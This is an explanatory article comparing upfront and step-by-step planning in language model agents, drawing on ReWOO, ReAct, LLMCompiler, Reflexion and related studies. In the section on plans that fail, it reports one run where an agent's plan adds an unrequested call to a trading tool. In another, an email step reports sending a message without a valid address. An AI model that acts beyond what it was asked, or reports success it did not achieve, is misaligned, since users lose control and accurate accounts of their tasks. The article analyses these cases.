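# Planning in Full Before Acting versus Planning Step by Step in Language Model Agents

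## What it means to plan before acting or while acting

A language model only takes in and produces text, so a developer has to connect it to other programs before it can search the web, query a database or book a flight. A *language model agent* is a model with such connections, which works on a task by calling tools or acting in an environment and reading the results. Most tasks that people give to agents take several actions in a row. The model can write out the whole sequence before acting, which is *upfront planning*, or choose one action at a time and read each result before choosing the next, which is *interleaved planning*.

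The basic unit of an agent's work is the *tool call*. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the process in its documentation page *How tool use works*. The model outputs a structured request, code outside the model carries out the operation, and the result is added to the conversation. The request names a tool, such as a search engine, and supplies its inputs, such as a query. The result is called an *observation*. It may be a page of search results, a row from a database or, often most usefully, an error message.

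An agent's *trajectory* is the full record of the model's reasoning, its calls and their results on one task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also uses "transcript" and "trace" for this record. The *harness*, or scaffold, is the software that keeps the record, runs the calls and feeds the results back to the model. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, uses "agent" for only the model and its prompting and treats the harness as separate, while Anthropic evaluates the model and harness together. The distinction matters here because the same model can plan upfront or one step at a time, depending largely on the harness and the instructions.

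### One question worked both ways

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) includes the question "Which company has more employees: Google or the parent company of Instagram?" The agent answers it from a knowledge base, a database of people, companies and places and the relations between them. The agent has 27 tools for such questions and needs three of them for this one. Find looks up an entry by name. Relate moves from one entry to another along a named relation, such as from a subsidiary to its owner. SelectBetween compares two entries on an attribute and returns one of them.

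An upfront planner reads the question and writes four calls, here in simplified notation:

1. #E1 = Find(Google)
2. #E2 = Find(Instagram)
3. #E3 = Relate(#E2, parent company)
4. #E4 = SelectBetween(#E1, #E3, employees, larger)

The names that begin with #E are *placeholders*. When the model writes the fourth line, no tool has run, and the plan doesn't mention Meta, the company that owns Instagram. The model may well have learned in training who owns Instagram, but the plan doesn't rely on that. #E3 stands for whatever company the third call returns, and the harness substitutes the real value when it reaches the placeholder. Once the plan is written, ordinary code can run all four calls without the model.

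The Google and Instagram lookups don't depend on each other, so the harness can run both at once. The search for the parent company has to wait for Instagram's entry, and the comparison has to wait for the results on both companies. A *dependency graph* is a drawing of the steps with an arrow wherever one step needs another's result. In this plan's graph, the longest chain of dependent steps contains three of the four calls.

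An interleaved agent can make exactly the same calls. The model first generates only Find(Google). The harness runs the call and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the question again with Google's entry included, then generates Find(Instagram). After receiving Instagram's entry, it requests the parent company, and the call returns Meta. The model then writes the comparison with the company's name already in the text. (Some interleaved agents issue independent calls together, so the two lookups could share a step.) The upfront planner ran the model once to choose its four calls. The interleaved agent ran it four times and could have changed its plan before each of the last three calls.

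That opportunity makes no difference if every call works. Suppose, though, that the knowledge base stores staff numbers under "employee_counts" and has no "employees" attribute, an example from Otani and colleagues. The comparison now fails in both designs. The interleaved agent reads the error and can try another name in its next step. The upfront plan has no fifth line to handle the error, so what happens next depends on whether the harness calls the model again for a new plan.

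The choice between the designs affects cost and speed, because an interleaved agent sends the question, the tool descriptions and a growing history through the model before every call, then waits for the tool to respond. Either design can be less accurate, because a full plan may rest on a guess that the first observation would have corrected, while a model that works step by step through a long task can drift away from the original goal. Planning in full also lets a person read what the agent will do before it acts. All four calls above can be read before the first one runs, with #E3 where a company's name will go, whereas an interleaved agent has chosen at most its next step. Chen and colleagues say this advantage requires an environment predictable enough for the plan to still hold when the agent reaches its later steps.

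### The formal difference

Otani and colleagues describe the agent as a *policy*, written π, which is a rule that takes in information and produces an action. Here the policy is the language model together with its instructions. The question is q, the tool calls in order are a₁, a₂ and so on, and the observations they return are o₁, o₂ and so on. The sign ~ means "drawn from". It is used because a language model samples its output from a probability distribution, so the output can differ between runs.

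In interleaved planning the policy runs before every action:

aₜ ~ π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

For the fourth call in the example, the bracket contains the question, the three earlier calls and their results, including the result that names Meta.

In upfront planning the policy runs once and produces the whole plan P = (a₁, …, aₙ):

P ~ π(q)

A plan written in full before acting can't draw on any observations, so everything in it has to come from the question, the instructions and tool descriptions given with the question, and what the model learned in training.

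*Replanning* brings the observations back in. If something goes wrong at step k, the harness can call the policy again with the record so far:

P′ ~ π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ)

The new plan P′ then replaces the rest of the old one. In the case of the missing "employees" attribute, k is 4 and o₄ is the error message.

An interleaved agent that has completed k steps chooses its next action using the question and the k previous calls and observations. A replanning agent at the same point uses the same information but produces the whole remaining plan instead of one step. Otani and colleagues conclude that an upfront planner that can replan has access to the same information as an interleaved one. The interleaved agent uses this information after every call, while the replanning agent uses it only when something triggers a new plan.

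The two planners in the study get the same tools and the same worked examples. Their instructions also match word for word, except that one has "generating the entire plan" where the other has "generating one action at a time".

If this analysis is right, it weakens much of the older evidence against upfront planning. Otani and colleagues point out that many earlier comparisons tested upfront planners that could not replan, so a poor score could reflect the lack of replanning rather than the planning in advance. When they allowed replanning in their own comparison, they found no consistent accuracy advantage for interleaving on well-defined data tasks.

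Still, the argument depends heavily on the phrase "has access to", because the observations reach the model only if something triggers a new call to the policy. In this study the trigger is an execution failure, which on the knowledge-base questions means a call that returns no valid result. Suppose Find(Instagram) had returned a different entry with the same name. The harness would have treated the call as successful, Relate might have returned some company, and the plan would have continued to a wrong answer without the model seeing the observation that revealed the mistake. An interleaved agent would have had that observation in its input at the next step, though it might not have noticed the problem. Timing also matters more when actions change things. A late correction to a database lookup takes a few more calls, but a late correction to a bank transfer may be useless. The equivalence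 therefore holds only at the moments when the agent replans, and a great deal depends on whether those are the right moments. Otani and colleagues acknowledge that step-by-step planning may remain preferable in exploratory or highly uncertain settings.

### Where four well-known methods fall

*ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), short for "reasoning without observation", is the purest case of upfront planning. The model writes every tool call before any tool has responded, using #E placeholders like those above. After the calls have run, another model call composes the answer from the plan and the results. In the notation, this is P ~ π(q) with no P′. The final model call can make up for some bad steps and failed tools, but it cannot request new tool calls.

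ReAct (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) is the standard interleaved design. The model produces actions, which go to a tool or an environment, and thoughts, which are passages of reasoning that change only the model's own context. It chooses each action based on all the earlier observations, and the paper's formula for this policy is the interleaved formula in slightly different notation.

A ReAct agent can still plan in its thoughts, and the worked examples in the ReAct prompts include thoughts of the form "I need to search x, find y, then find z". The design is interleaved because nothing binds the agent to such a plan. Instead of running x, y and z from the thought, the harness runs one action and returns the observation, and the model then chooses the next action and may drop y altogether. Otani and colleagues avoid confusing these thoughts with a plan the harness will execute by using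 "plan" only for a sequence of tool calls of the second kind, and the formulas above use the word in that sense. A person can also read the thoughts, and Yao and colleagues show that editing them in mid-task can correct the agent's behaviour. This supervision takes place during the run, whereas a ReWOO plan allows supervision before the run starts.

Plan-and-Solve is harder to classify. It often appears alongside ReWOO as a method that plans first, and an early survey, *Understanding the planning of LLM agents* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), lists it among "decomposition-first" methods, in contrast to "interleaved" ones such as ReAct. But Plan-and-Solve is a prompting method that involves no tools or observations. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaces an existing prompt, "Let's think step by step", with an instruction to understand the problem, devise a plan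 and then carry it out. The model writes the plan and the solution in a single output, and a short second prompt only extracts the final answer. Given the question about Google and Instagram, a model under this prompt would have to rely on whatever headcounts it remembered.

A model reads its own output as it writes, so the later lines of a Plan-and-Solve answer can use numbers that the model worked out a few lines earlier. A ReWOO plan cannot use its intermediate results this way, because they do not exist until the tools have run. Strictly speaking, Plan-and-Solve is not an agent design, because it calls no tools. Its results bear on whether planning helps a model reason, but they cannot settle how an agent should deal with information from outside. The survey's categories blur this distinction because they sort methods by how the model breaks up a problem. For example, Huang and colleagues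 put plain chain-of-thought prompting under the interleaved heading, although it asks a model to write out its reasoning without calling any tools.

Reflexion revises on a longer timescale than any of these. In the procedure that Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, describe, the agent makes a whole attempt at a task and an evaluator scores it. If the attempt failed, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, and a fresh attempt begins with that account in the model's input. Some other method has to choose the actions inside each attempt; Shinn and colleagues use ReAct for some tasks and chain-of-thought for others. If m stands for the stored reflections, a Reflexion agent with ReAct inside it follows

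aₜ ~ π(q, m, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

where m stays fixed from the start of an attempt to its end. Such an agent does respond to every observation, but ReAct supplies that response, and Reflexion only changes m between attempts.

This also separates Reflexion from replanning as defined above. Replanning keeps the k steps the agent has already taken and changes what comes after them, while Reflexion abandons the attempt and keeps the lesson drawn from it. In the household simulation, one of Shinn and colleagues' tests, the environment resets before each new trial, so the method in this form needs a task that the agent can restart.

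## How a complete plan is written and carried out

A single instruction can be enough to make a language model write a complete plan. The one in Plan-and-Solve is two sentences long. Wang and colleagues also wrote a longer version, PS+, which tells the model to extract the relevant variables and their numbers, calculate intermediate results, and pay attention to arithmetic and common sense.

With the older prompt "Let's think step by step", GPT-3 got 46 of 100 problems wrong from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. Wang and colleagues attributed 27 of these errors to misunderstanding the problem, 12 to a missing step and 7 to bad arithmetic. They added the plan to prevent missing steps, and much of the extra wording in PS+ to prevent arithmetic errors. On the same 100 problems, PS+ cut missing-step errors from 12 to 7 and arithmetic errors from 7 to 5. Misunderstandings stayed at 27,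 which isn't surprising, since a model that has misread a problem will base its plan on that misreading.

Across six arithmetic datasets, average accuracy rose from 70.4% with the older prompt to 72.9% with Plan-and-Solve and 76.7% with PS+. Without using any examples, PS+ came close to the 77.6% scored by a prompt with hand-written worked examples. On four datasets of common-sense questions and symbol puzzles, the gains from PS+ ranged from under 2 points to over 10.

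The planning itself seems to account for part of this. A prompt that told the model to extract the variables and then solve the problem, without mentioning a plan, scored 50.5% on GSM8K, below the older prompt's 56.4%. But small changes in wording also affected the scores. On AQuA, a set of 254 algebra questions, three phrasings of PS+ scored 42.9%, 43.7% and 46.0%. The main results use the highest score, which makes the method look slightly better. All the figures come from text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model, and are now mainly of historical interest.

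In Plan-and-Solve, the model carries out its own plan, so the plan can take any form. If ordinary code carries out the steps, the plan needs a stricter format.

### ReWOO's Planner, Workers and Solver

Xu and colleagues divide ReWOO into three parts. The Planner is a language model whose prompt lists the tools, with a note on when each is useful, and gives one or more example plans. It writes its plan in pairs: a line of plain English that describes the step, and a placeholder with the tool call that will fill it. With the knowledge-base tools from the earlier example, the plan for the question about Google and Instagram's parent company would look like this:

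- Plan: Look up Google. #E1 = Find[Google]
- Plan: Look up Instagram. #E2 = Find[Instagram]
- Plan: Get the company that owns Instagram. #E3 = Relate[#E2, parent company]
- Plan: Pick the company with more employees. #E4 = SelectBetween[#E1, #E3, employees, larger]

The Workers, which are the tools, fill the placeholders in order, so they have replaced #E3 with "Meta" by the time the last call runs. That call returns "Google".

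The Solver is the final model call. It reads the question and the four plan lines, each followed by the evidence its Worker returned, and writes the answer, "Google". Its prompt also contains a warning to use the evidence with caution because long passages may include irrelevant material. Xu and colleagues report that this warning improved ReWOO's performance.

The Solver has almost nothing to do here, because a knowledge base returns short, clean values. Most of ReWOO's tools return text, however, and a whole Wikipedia page would make a very poor search query for the next step. Xu and colleagues therefore include a tool called LLM, which is another language model call. In one published run, the question is who featured on a number one single by the singer Melanie C and died in a car accident in 2002. The plan searches Wikipedia for Melanie C (#E1), asks the LLM tool who featured on the single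 given #E1, searches Wikipedia for that person (#E2), and asks the LLM tool whether #E2 died in a car accident. A language model can therefore run in the middle of a ReWOO plan, but it only supplies a missing value and can't change the steps that follow.

That run also had two errors but still produced the right answer, Lisa "Left Eye" Lopes. The first search failed to find a page for Melanie C, so the LLM tool must have named Lopes from its training. Then the Planner gave the last call #E2, which held only Lopes's name, as context instead of #E3, the page about her that the plan had just fetched. The LLM tool still answered "Yes".

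### What a placeholder can't do

A placeholder works like a variable in a computer program. The Planner can write Relate[#E2, parent company] without seeing Instagram's entry, as long as it can reasonably expect #E2 to be an entry for something that a company owns. That expectation is enough to determine which tool to call and where the unknown value goes.

The value can't affect which call comes next, though. If the firm in the question turned out to have no parent company, a person would compare the firm itself with Google. A ReWOO plan puts #E3 into the fourth call even if it contains an error message. The number of steps can't depend on a result either. A question about every company that Meta owns needs one lookup per company, but the Planner has to write the lookups before any tool has returned the list.

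The Planner can use the LLM tool to include a simple choice within one step. For example, it could ask the tool for "the parent company in #E3, or Instagram if there is none". But this only allows a choice between values. The plan can't switch to a different tool or add two more steps if the second case needs them.

### Plans as graphs

A list of steps is the least expressive format, and code that follows it literally runs one call at a time. But the placeholders contain the dependency graph, since a step has to wait only for the steps whose placeholders appear in its brackets. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) presents a system built around this fact, LLMCompiler, named after the compilers that find independent instructions in ordinary programs.

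In LLMCompiler's example, the question is how much Microsoft's market value would have to rise to exceed Apple's. The planner writes two searches, $1 and $2, and a calculation, $3, that uses both results. The Task Fetching Unit, which is plain queueing code, replaces placeholders such as $1 with the actual results and releases each call as soon as its inputs are available. The tools run the released calls at the same time. In the Google and Instagram plan, the search for Instagram's owner could begin while the Google lookup was still running. The planner also sends out each step once it is written, so the first search can start before the plan is complete. On one set of questions, this streaming alone made the system up to 1.3 times faster.

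Kim and colleagues compared LLMCompiler with ReAct and with OpenAI's parallel function calling. In parallel function calling, the model chooses several calls at once but still reads their results before it chooses more. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo for the first two question sets below and GPT-4 Turbo for the third. The table gives average seconds per question and the cost per thousand questions, at the prices of the time.

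| Question set | ReAct | OpenAI parallel calls | LLMCompiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA comparisons (two independent searches) | 7.1 s, $5.00 | 4.4 s, $2.66 | 4.0 s, $1.47 |
| Movie Recommendation (eight independent searches) | 20.5 s, $20.46 | 7.4 s, $6.14 | 5.5 s, $3.04 |
| ParallelQA (searches, then arithmetic on the results) | 35.9 s, $480 | 19.3 s, $260 | 16.7 s, $103 |

LLMCompiler's speed-up over ReAct is largest for the film questions, where eight searches can overlap, and smallest for HotpotQA, where only two can. It also costs less than ReAct because it calls the model less often and because the examples in its planner's prompt are short, containing plans but no observations. When steps depend on each other, LLMCompiler needs fewer model calls than OpenAI's method. For a question that takes some searches, then two sums, then a comparison of the sums, OpenAI's method needs three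 rounds of calls, while LLMCompiler plans all the steps in one.

Accuracy was about the same as ReAct's on HotpotQA and ParallelQA and nearly 5 points higher on the film questions. Kim and colleagues added instructions to ReAct's prompt for HotpotQA and ParallelQA because ReAct often repeated calls or stopped early.

A graph doesn't always save time. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, LLMCompiler with GPT-4 took 26.7 seconds per task, compared with 19.9 for ReAct. LLMCompiler spent time writing the plan and opening every item that a search returned, usually ten. The extra reading helped it buy a suitable item in 55.6% of tasks, compared with 35.2% for ReAct. Kim and colleagues observed that ReAct tended to commit to an item before it had gathered enough details.

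The planner also has to be able to draw the graph in advance. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. A common strategy is to propose many partial solutions, keep the promising ones and start the next round from those. The planner can't plan that round until it knows which partial solutions were kept, so Kim and colleagues had LLMCompiler replan after each round. With GPT-4, it solved about as many games as Tree-of-Thoughts, the sequential method it imitated, but took 84 seconds instead of 241.

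### Plans as programs

An agent doesn't always need a new plan when its next step depends on a result. Kim and colleagues point out that for simple if-else choices, a planner could write both branches beforehand, and the intermediate result would determine which one runs. A plan with branches like these is a program. Placeholders can only fill in values for steps that are already fixed, while branches allow the steps themselves to vary with the result.

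In the notation used earlier, an upfront planner still draws the plan once, P ~ π(q). But where a list fixes the actions a₁, …, aₙ apart from their blanks, a program is a rule that turns observations into actions:

aₜ = P(o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

The text of the program still can't draw on any observations, but its behaviour can.

*RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) takes a finished plan written in ordinary English and carries it out. A few reserved words control the order of the steps. GOTO jumps to a numbered step. IF attaches a condition to an instruction, and at that point a language model judges from the record so far whether the condition holds. An IF with a GOTO inside it makes a loop. FORALL repeats an instruction for every item in a list, which can come from an earlier step's output, so it can handle the question about every company that Meta owns. Srivastava and colleagues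 added FORALL because language models often process only some of the items when asked to process all of them.

With an IF, the plan for the Google question could survive the missing "employees" attribute:

- 5\. IF #E4 is an error, #E4 = SelectBetween[#E1, #E3, employee_counts, larger]

This line works only if whoever wrote the plan anticipated "employee_counts" as a possible name. A program can handle the cases its writer anticipated, but each additional case makes the program longer.

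Srivastava and colleagues report that RunAgent beat plain language models and PlanGEN, an earlier planning system, on planning tasks and science problems. RunAgent also derives constraints from the task, checks each step against them and retries the steps that fail, so its results can't be attributed to the control words alone.

The difference between choosing steps and writing a program is clearer in robotics. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) compares two systems, SayCan and Code as Policies. In SayCan, a model scores a fixed menu of skills, and the robot carries out the best one before the next choice. In Code as Policies, the model writes a Python program that queries the robot's perception, does the geometry and calls the motor controls. The program can also contain feedback loops. Engineers can keep it after the task ends and rerun it, compare it with an earlier version or repair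 a routine that failed.

### Training a model to plan

A ReWOO plan contains no tool results, so a model can learn to write one without any tool output in its training examples. Xu and colleagues used this to train a much smaller model to plan. They had text-davinci-003 write 4,000 plans for questions from HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and kept the roughly 2,000 that led to correct answers. They then fine-tuned Alpaca 7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA 7B trained to follow instructions, on those plans using one consumer graphics card.

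ReWOO did about as well on HotpotQA, TriviaQA and StrategyQA when the resulting Planner 7B replaced GPT-3.5, a model 25 times its size. The training questions came from HotpotQA and TriviaQA, so only StrategyQA tests whether the skill carries over to new kinds of question. The training plans used just two tools, Wikipedia and LLM, but Xu and colleagues noticed that Planner 7B used Google and the calculator better than plain Alpaca did when the prompt described them. The experiment replaced only the Planner, so the small model never had to read evidence or write an answer.

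Keeping only the plans that end in a correct answer is a sensible filter, but it lets some flawed plans through. The Melanie C plan would have passed despite its useless first search and misplaced placeholder.

Wei, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond ReAct*, a paper published at the AAAI conference in 2026, train a planner to write whole dependency graphs. They had no supply of hard questions with known plans, so they produced both with another model, DeepSeek-V3, in three stages:

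1. DeepSeek-V3 receives some of the tools from a library of 4,535 and writes a complicated but consistent workflow with them.
2. It writes a user's request that the workflow would satisfy.
3. It plans again from the request alone, and this second plan becomes the reference answer, in case the request had lost some of the original intent.

The planners are Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They first learn to imitate 3,000 of these examples. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model writes plans, receives a score for each and shifts towards the kind that score well. For this stage Wei and colleagues selected requests that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, since the others would teach it little. A plan that code can't parse, or whose steps wait for each other in a circle, scores −10. A plan with steps cut off from the rest scores −2. Any other plan scores

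R = 5 × F1 + 5 (if the plan matches the reference exactly)

where F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines two shares: how many of the plan's arrows are in the reference, and how many of the reference's arrows are in the plan.

On the hard test set, the 8-billion-parameter planner matched the reference graph exactly for 29.5% of requests after imitation and 31.9% after reinforcement learning, compared with 9.8% for GPT-4o and 10.6% for Claude 3.7. The planner therefore had most of its lead over the larger models before reinforcement learning began. Wei and colleagues call reinforcement learning crucial for connecting the tools correctly, but it raised the F1 score for arrows only from 0.657 to 0.659. Arrows are clearly harder to get right than the choice of tools, on which the same planner scored 0.904. Wei and colleagues don't report results for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, because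 its training was too unstable. They suggest that a model that small learns to write low-effort plans that merely avoid the penalties.

I would be wary of these percentages for another reason.

DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reference plans, yet it matched only 8.2% of them when Wei and colleagues tested it like the other models. This suggests that many requests have several workable plans, and that exact match partly measures whether a model chose the same one as the reference. The reward has the same weakness, because no tools run during training and a sound plan loses points if it differs from the reference.

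On StableToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks with simulated tools, the 8-billion-parameter planner completed 59.8% of tasks when GPT-4o carried out its plans, while GPT-4 with ReAct completed 48.2%. Wei and colleagues conclude that planning strategy can matter more than model capability, but the two setups also used different models to execute the steps. GPT-4 reached 70.3% with a tree search that can back up and try another route, though it needed far more steps.

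The trained planner's clearest advantage is that it needs few inference steps. It averaged 2.29 per task, compared with 3.3 to 4.2 for GPT-4 with ReAct, depending on the type of task. DTA-Llama, which issues parallel calls over several rounds, took only slightly more steps than the planner and has a higher reported success rate. Wei and colleagues attribute that higher rate to DTA-Llama being able to correct errors between rounds, while their own planner gets one attempt at the whole graph. *GAP* (2025) also combines dependency graphs with reinforcement learning to find the tool calls that an agent can make in parallel.

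### Reasonable plans that fail

Every placeholder in a plan depends on a guess about what a tool will return, and better training can't remove that guess. Xu and colleagues describe a plan that searches Wikipedia for a person and then asks the LLM tool to extract the person's age from the page. Both steps are reasonable, but the plan fails if the page doesn't give an age. They also read 100 of ReWOO's failures on HotpotQA and found that Wikipedia had not returned the relevant information in 29 of them, compared with 20 of 100 ReAct failures.

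A wrong expectation about a step's result does more harm when the next step acts on the world. In one run shown by Xu and colleagues, the user wanted to email the computer scientist Yann LeCun about a teaching job. The plan was to search Google for his address, store the result as #E3 and send the email to #E3. The search returned "@lecun.org. @fb.com. @courant.nyu.edu.", which has three domains but no complete address. The email step ran anyway, and the tool reported that it had sent the message.

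In another run, the user asked only whether any stock was worth buying, but the plan ended with a call to a trading tool. The call returned nothing. Anyone who read the plan before it ran could have removed that call.

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people judge plans by reading them. The study gave 126 people 300 maths and trivia questions, with two model-written plans for each. Participants picked the plan they expected to help more, then followed one of the two, chosen at random, using a calculator or a web search. A plan was rated as more helpful if it led people to correct answers more often and faster, after an adjustment for each person's skill.

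The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one in 52.0% of the maths pairs and 55.7% of the trivia pairs, where chance would give 50%. People also did about equally well with the plan they had chosen and the one they had rejected, so they didn't know which plan suited them personally. As a judge, GPT-4o picked the more helpful plan only slightly more often, in 58.7% of the maths pairs and 56.3% of the trivia pairs.

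People tended to prefer shorter plans and, on trivia questions, plans that repeated the question's words. Some flaws became clear only when people followed the plan. For a question about the film director Andrew Stanton, participants preferred a plan with a step to find his "biggest box office hit" over one with a step to find his "major films". Five of those who followed the preferred plan entered that phrase in the search tool and found the wrong film. Balepur and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts by people and a GPT-4o agent to use the least helpful plans. Most failed because the person or agent carried out valid steps badly.

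These participants chose between two plans that the researchers had already checked for quality, which is harder than spotting a trade that nobody asked for. To test attention, the researchers also included some pairs in which one plan was clearly incorrect. Only seven people failed the study's attention checks.

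## How agents reason between actions

A ReAct agent writes no complete plan that a person could check before it starts. It plans in its thoughts instead, and ReAct treats writing a thought as one more kind of action. In the notation of Yao and colleagues, an agent starts with a set A of actions that affect its environment, such as a web search. ReAct enlarges the set to

Â = A ∪ L

where L is everything that language can express. Writing a thought means choosing something from L.

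### The ReAct loop

For question answering, Yao and colleagues gave the model three actions. search[name] returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that name, or five similar names if the page doesn't exist. lookup[word] returns the next sentence on the page containing the word, like a browser's find function. finish[answer] ends the run. Each step before finish consists of a thought, an action and an observation.

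With these tools, a run on the question about Google and Instagram's parent company might go like this:

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need Google's headcount, then the headcount of Instagram's owner. | search[Google] | Five sentences about Google, with no headcount |
| 2 | The opening doesn't give it. I'll look further down the page. | lookup[employees] | A sentence with Google's headcount |
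| 3 | Next I need Instagram's owner. | search[parent company of Instagram] | No such page; a list of similar names includes "Instagram" |
| 4 | Instagram's own page should name the owner. | search[Instagram] | Five sentences, one of which names Meta |
| 5 | The owner is Meta. | search[Meta Platforms] | Five sentences about Meta, with no headcount |
| 6 | I'll look further down again. | lookup[employees] | A sentence with Meta's headcount |
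| 7 | Google's number is larger. | finish[Google] | |

The search in step 3 fails because no page has that title. The model then uses the suggested names to word a better search, whereas a ReWOO plan would have passed the error message on to the next call.

Yao and colleagues deliberately kept the search tool weak so that the model had to work out in words what to look for. They also showed it how to recover from a failed search. In one of the six worked examples in the prompt for these questions, a search for "Adam Clayton Powell" finds no page, so the agent picks "Adam Clayton Powell (film)" from the suggestions.

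On questions like this one, the model writes a thought before every action. In household tasks, which can take more than 50 actions, Yao and colleagues let the model decide when to write one.

### The original results

The main experiments used PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, with no further training. Yao and colleagues built most of the baselines by deleting parts of ReAct's worked examples. They kept only the thoughts to make a plain chain-of-thought prompt, and only the actions and observations to make an agent that never writes down its reasoning. A stronger version of chain-of-thought samples 21 chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer.

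HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia pages. FEVER contains claims that the model must mark as supported, refuted or lacking evidence. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain-of-thought, majority of 21 | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
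| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, with the majority vote as a fallback | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote, with ReAct as a fallback | 34.2 | 64.6 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct scored two points below chain-of-thought and slightly below a prompt that asked for an answer with no reasoning or tools. On FEVER, it scored 4.6 points higher than chain-of-thought. Yao and colleagues suggest that looking things up matters more on FEVER because a true claim and a false one may differ only in a small detail.

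To explain why ReAct scored lower than chain-of-thought on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues read 100 runs from each method, half with correct answers and half with wrong ones. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But faulty reasoning caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for chain-of-thought. In one common pattern, the model repeated an earlier thought and action and couldn't get out of the loop. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed a search that returned nothing useful. The researchers think the fixed alternation of thought, action and observation leaves the model less free to structure its reasoning.

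The two methods therefore failed for different reasons, and combining them worked better than using either alone. One combination starts with ReAct and uses the majority vote if ReAct has no answer after seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. The other starts with the vote and switches to ReAct if fewer than half of the sampled answers agree. Systems trained specifically for these datasets were still far ahead, at 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on FEVER.

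Thoughts made a bigger difference when the agent had to act for longer. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house, where a typical task is to examine a piece of paper under a desk lamp. Over 134 games, ReAct succeeded in 71% with the best of six prompts and 57% on average across all six. The actions-only agent succeeded in 45% with its best prompt, and BUTLER, a system trained on 100,000 expert runs for each type of task, in 37%. Without thoughts, the agent failed to break the goal into parts or lost track of what it had already done.

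The content of the thoughts also seemed to matter. Yao and colleagues tried a version in which thoughts could only break down the current goal and state the current subgoal. It reached 53% with its best prompt. The model no longer wrote thoughts about where an object was likely to be or whether it had finished a subgoal, and it made mistakes on both.

In the WebShop simulation, ReAct bought an item that met every requirement in 40.0% of 500 tasks, compared with 30.1% for the actions-only agent and 29.1% for the better of two trained systems. Human experts did so in 59.6%.

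### Reflexion: learning from a failed attempt

A ReAct agent that gets stuck in a loop has no way to start again with a better idea. Reflexion lets it try again using written reflections on its earlier failures, without changing the model's weights. In Shinn and colleagues' design, an Actor, such as a ReAct agent, attempts the task and an Evaluator scores each attempt. After a failure, a Self-Reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections, then writes an account of the failure. The Actor's memory usually holds one to three of these reflections, which it reads on its next attempt. The cycle ends when the Evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out.

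In one published run, an agent uses a reflection on a failed attempt to change its approach. Asked to examine a mug with a desk lamp, it searches the drawers, finds a mug on desk 1 and takes it, then goes to desk 2 to look for a lamp. There is no lamp there, but the agent tries to use one anyway and fails. In its reflection, it writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second attempt, the agent goes straight to desk 1, picks up the mug and turns on the lamp.

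The agent took the mug first again, ignoring its own advice about the order. Knowing the lamp's location did help, but only because the game had put everything back in the same place.

Reflexion, using ReAct as the Actor and GPT-3 as the model, completed 130 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks within 12 attempts. The largest gain came on the second attempt, and smaller gains continued through the last. Shinn and colleagues also tested a plain ReAct agent that restarted after each failure without reflecting. That agent stopped improving after six or seven attempts, and Reflexion finished 22 percentage points ahead of it.

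On 100 HotpotQA questions, Reflexion raised ReAct's accuracy from 39% to 51% with GPT-4 and from 30% to 55% with the older text-davinci-003. Agents that retried without reflections solved none of the questions they had failed the first time. To check whether the written reflection mattered, Shinn and colleagues also gave an agent the record of its last attempt with no commentary. Adding the reflection to that record improved accuracy by 8 points.

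#### What Reflexion needs

The method needs a reliable score as well as a task that the agent can restart. In ALFWorld, a simple rule was enough. An attempt counted as failed if the agent got the same response to the same action more than three times in a row or took more than 30 actions. For HotpotQA, the Evaluator compared each answer with the correct one. That is reasonable in an experiment, but someone who asks an agent a real question doesn't have the correct answer.

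For each programming problem, the model wrote up to six tests of its own and revised any program that failed them. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with GPT-4.

| Problem set | One attempt | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 |
| LeetCode Hard, Python | 7.5 | 15.0 |

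Reflexion did worse than a single attempt on MBPP in Python. Shinn and colleagues blame tests that let wrong programs through. Of the programs that passed the model's tests, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. This can't fully explain the drop, because when a wrong program passes, the agent stops early and submits the program it already had. To fall below its original score, the agent has to spoil correct programs. The Rust version of MBPP also had the same rate of wrong programs passing, and Reflexion improved the score there. Tests that reject correct programs are a likelier cause. On MBPP in Python, 59% of the programs that failed the model's tests were correct, the highest share of the four sets for which Shinn and colleagues report it.

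A further test on the 50 hard Rust problems supports this. The agent solved 60% in a single attempt and 68% when it both ran tests and wrote reflections. Running tests without reflecting left it at 60%, and reflecting without tests lowered it to 52% because it kept editing programs that already worked.

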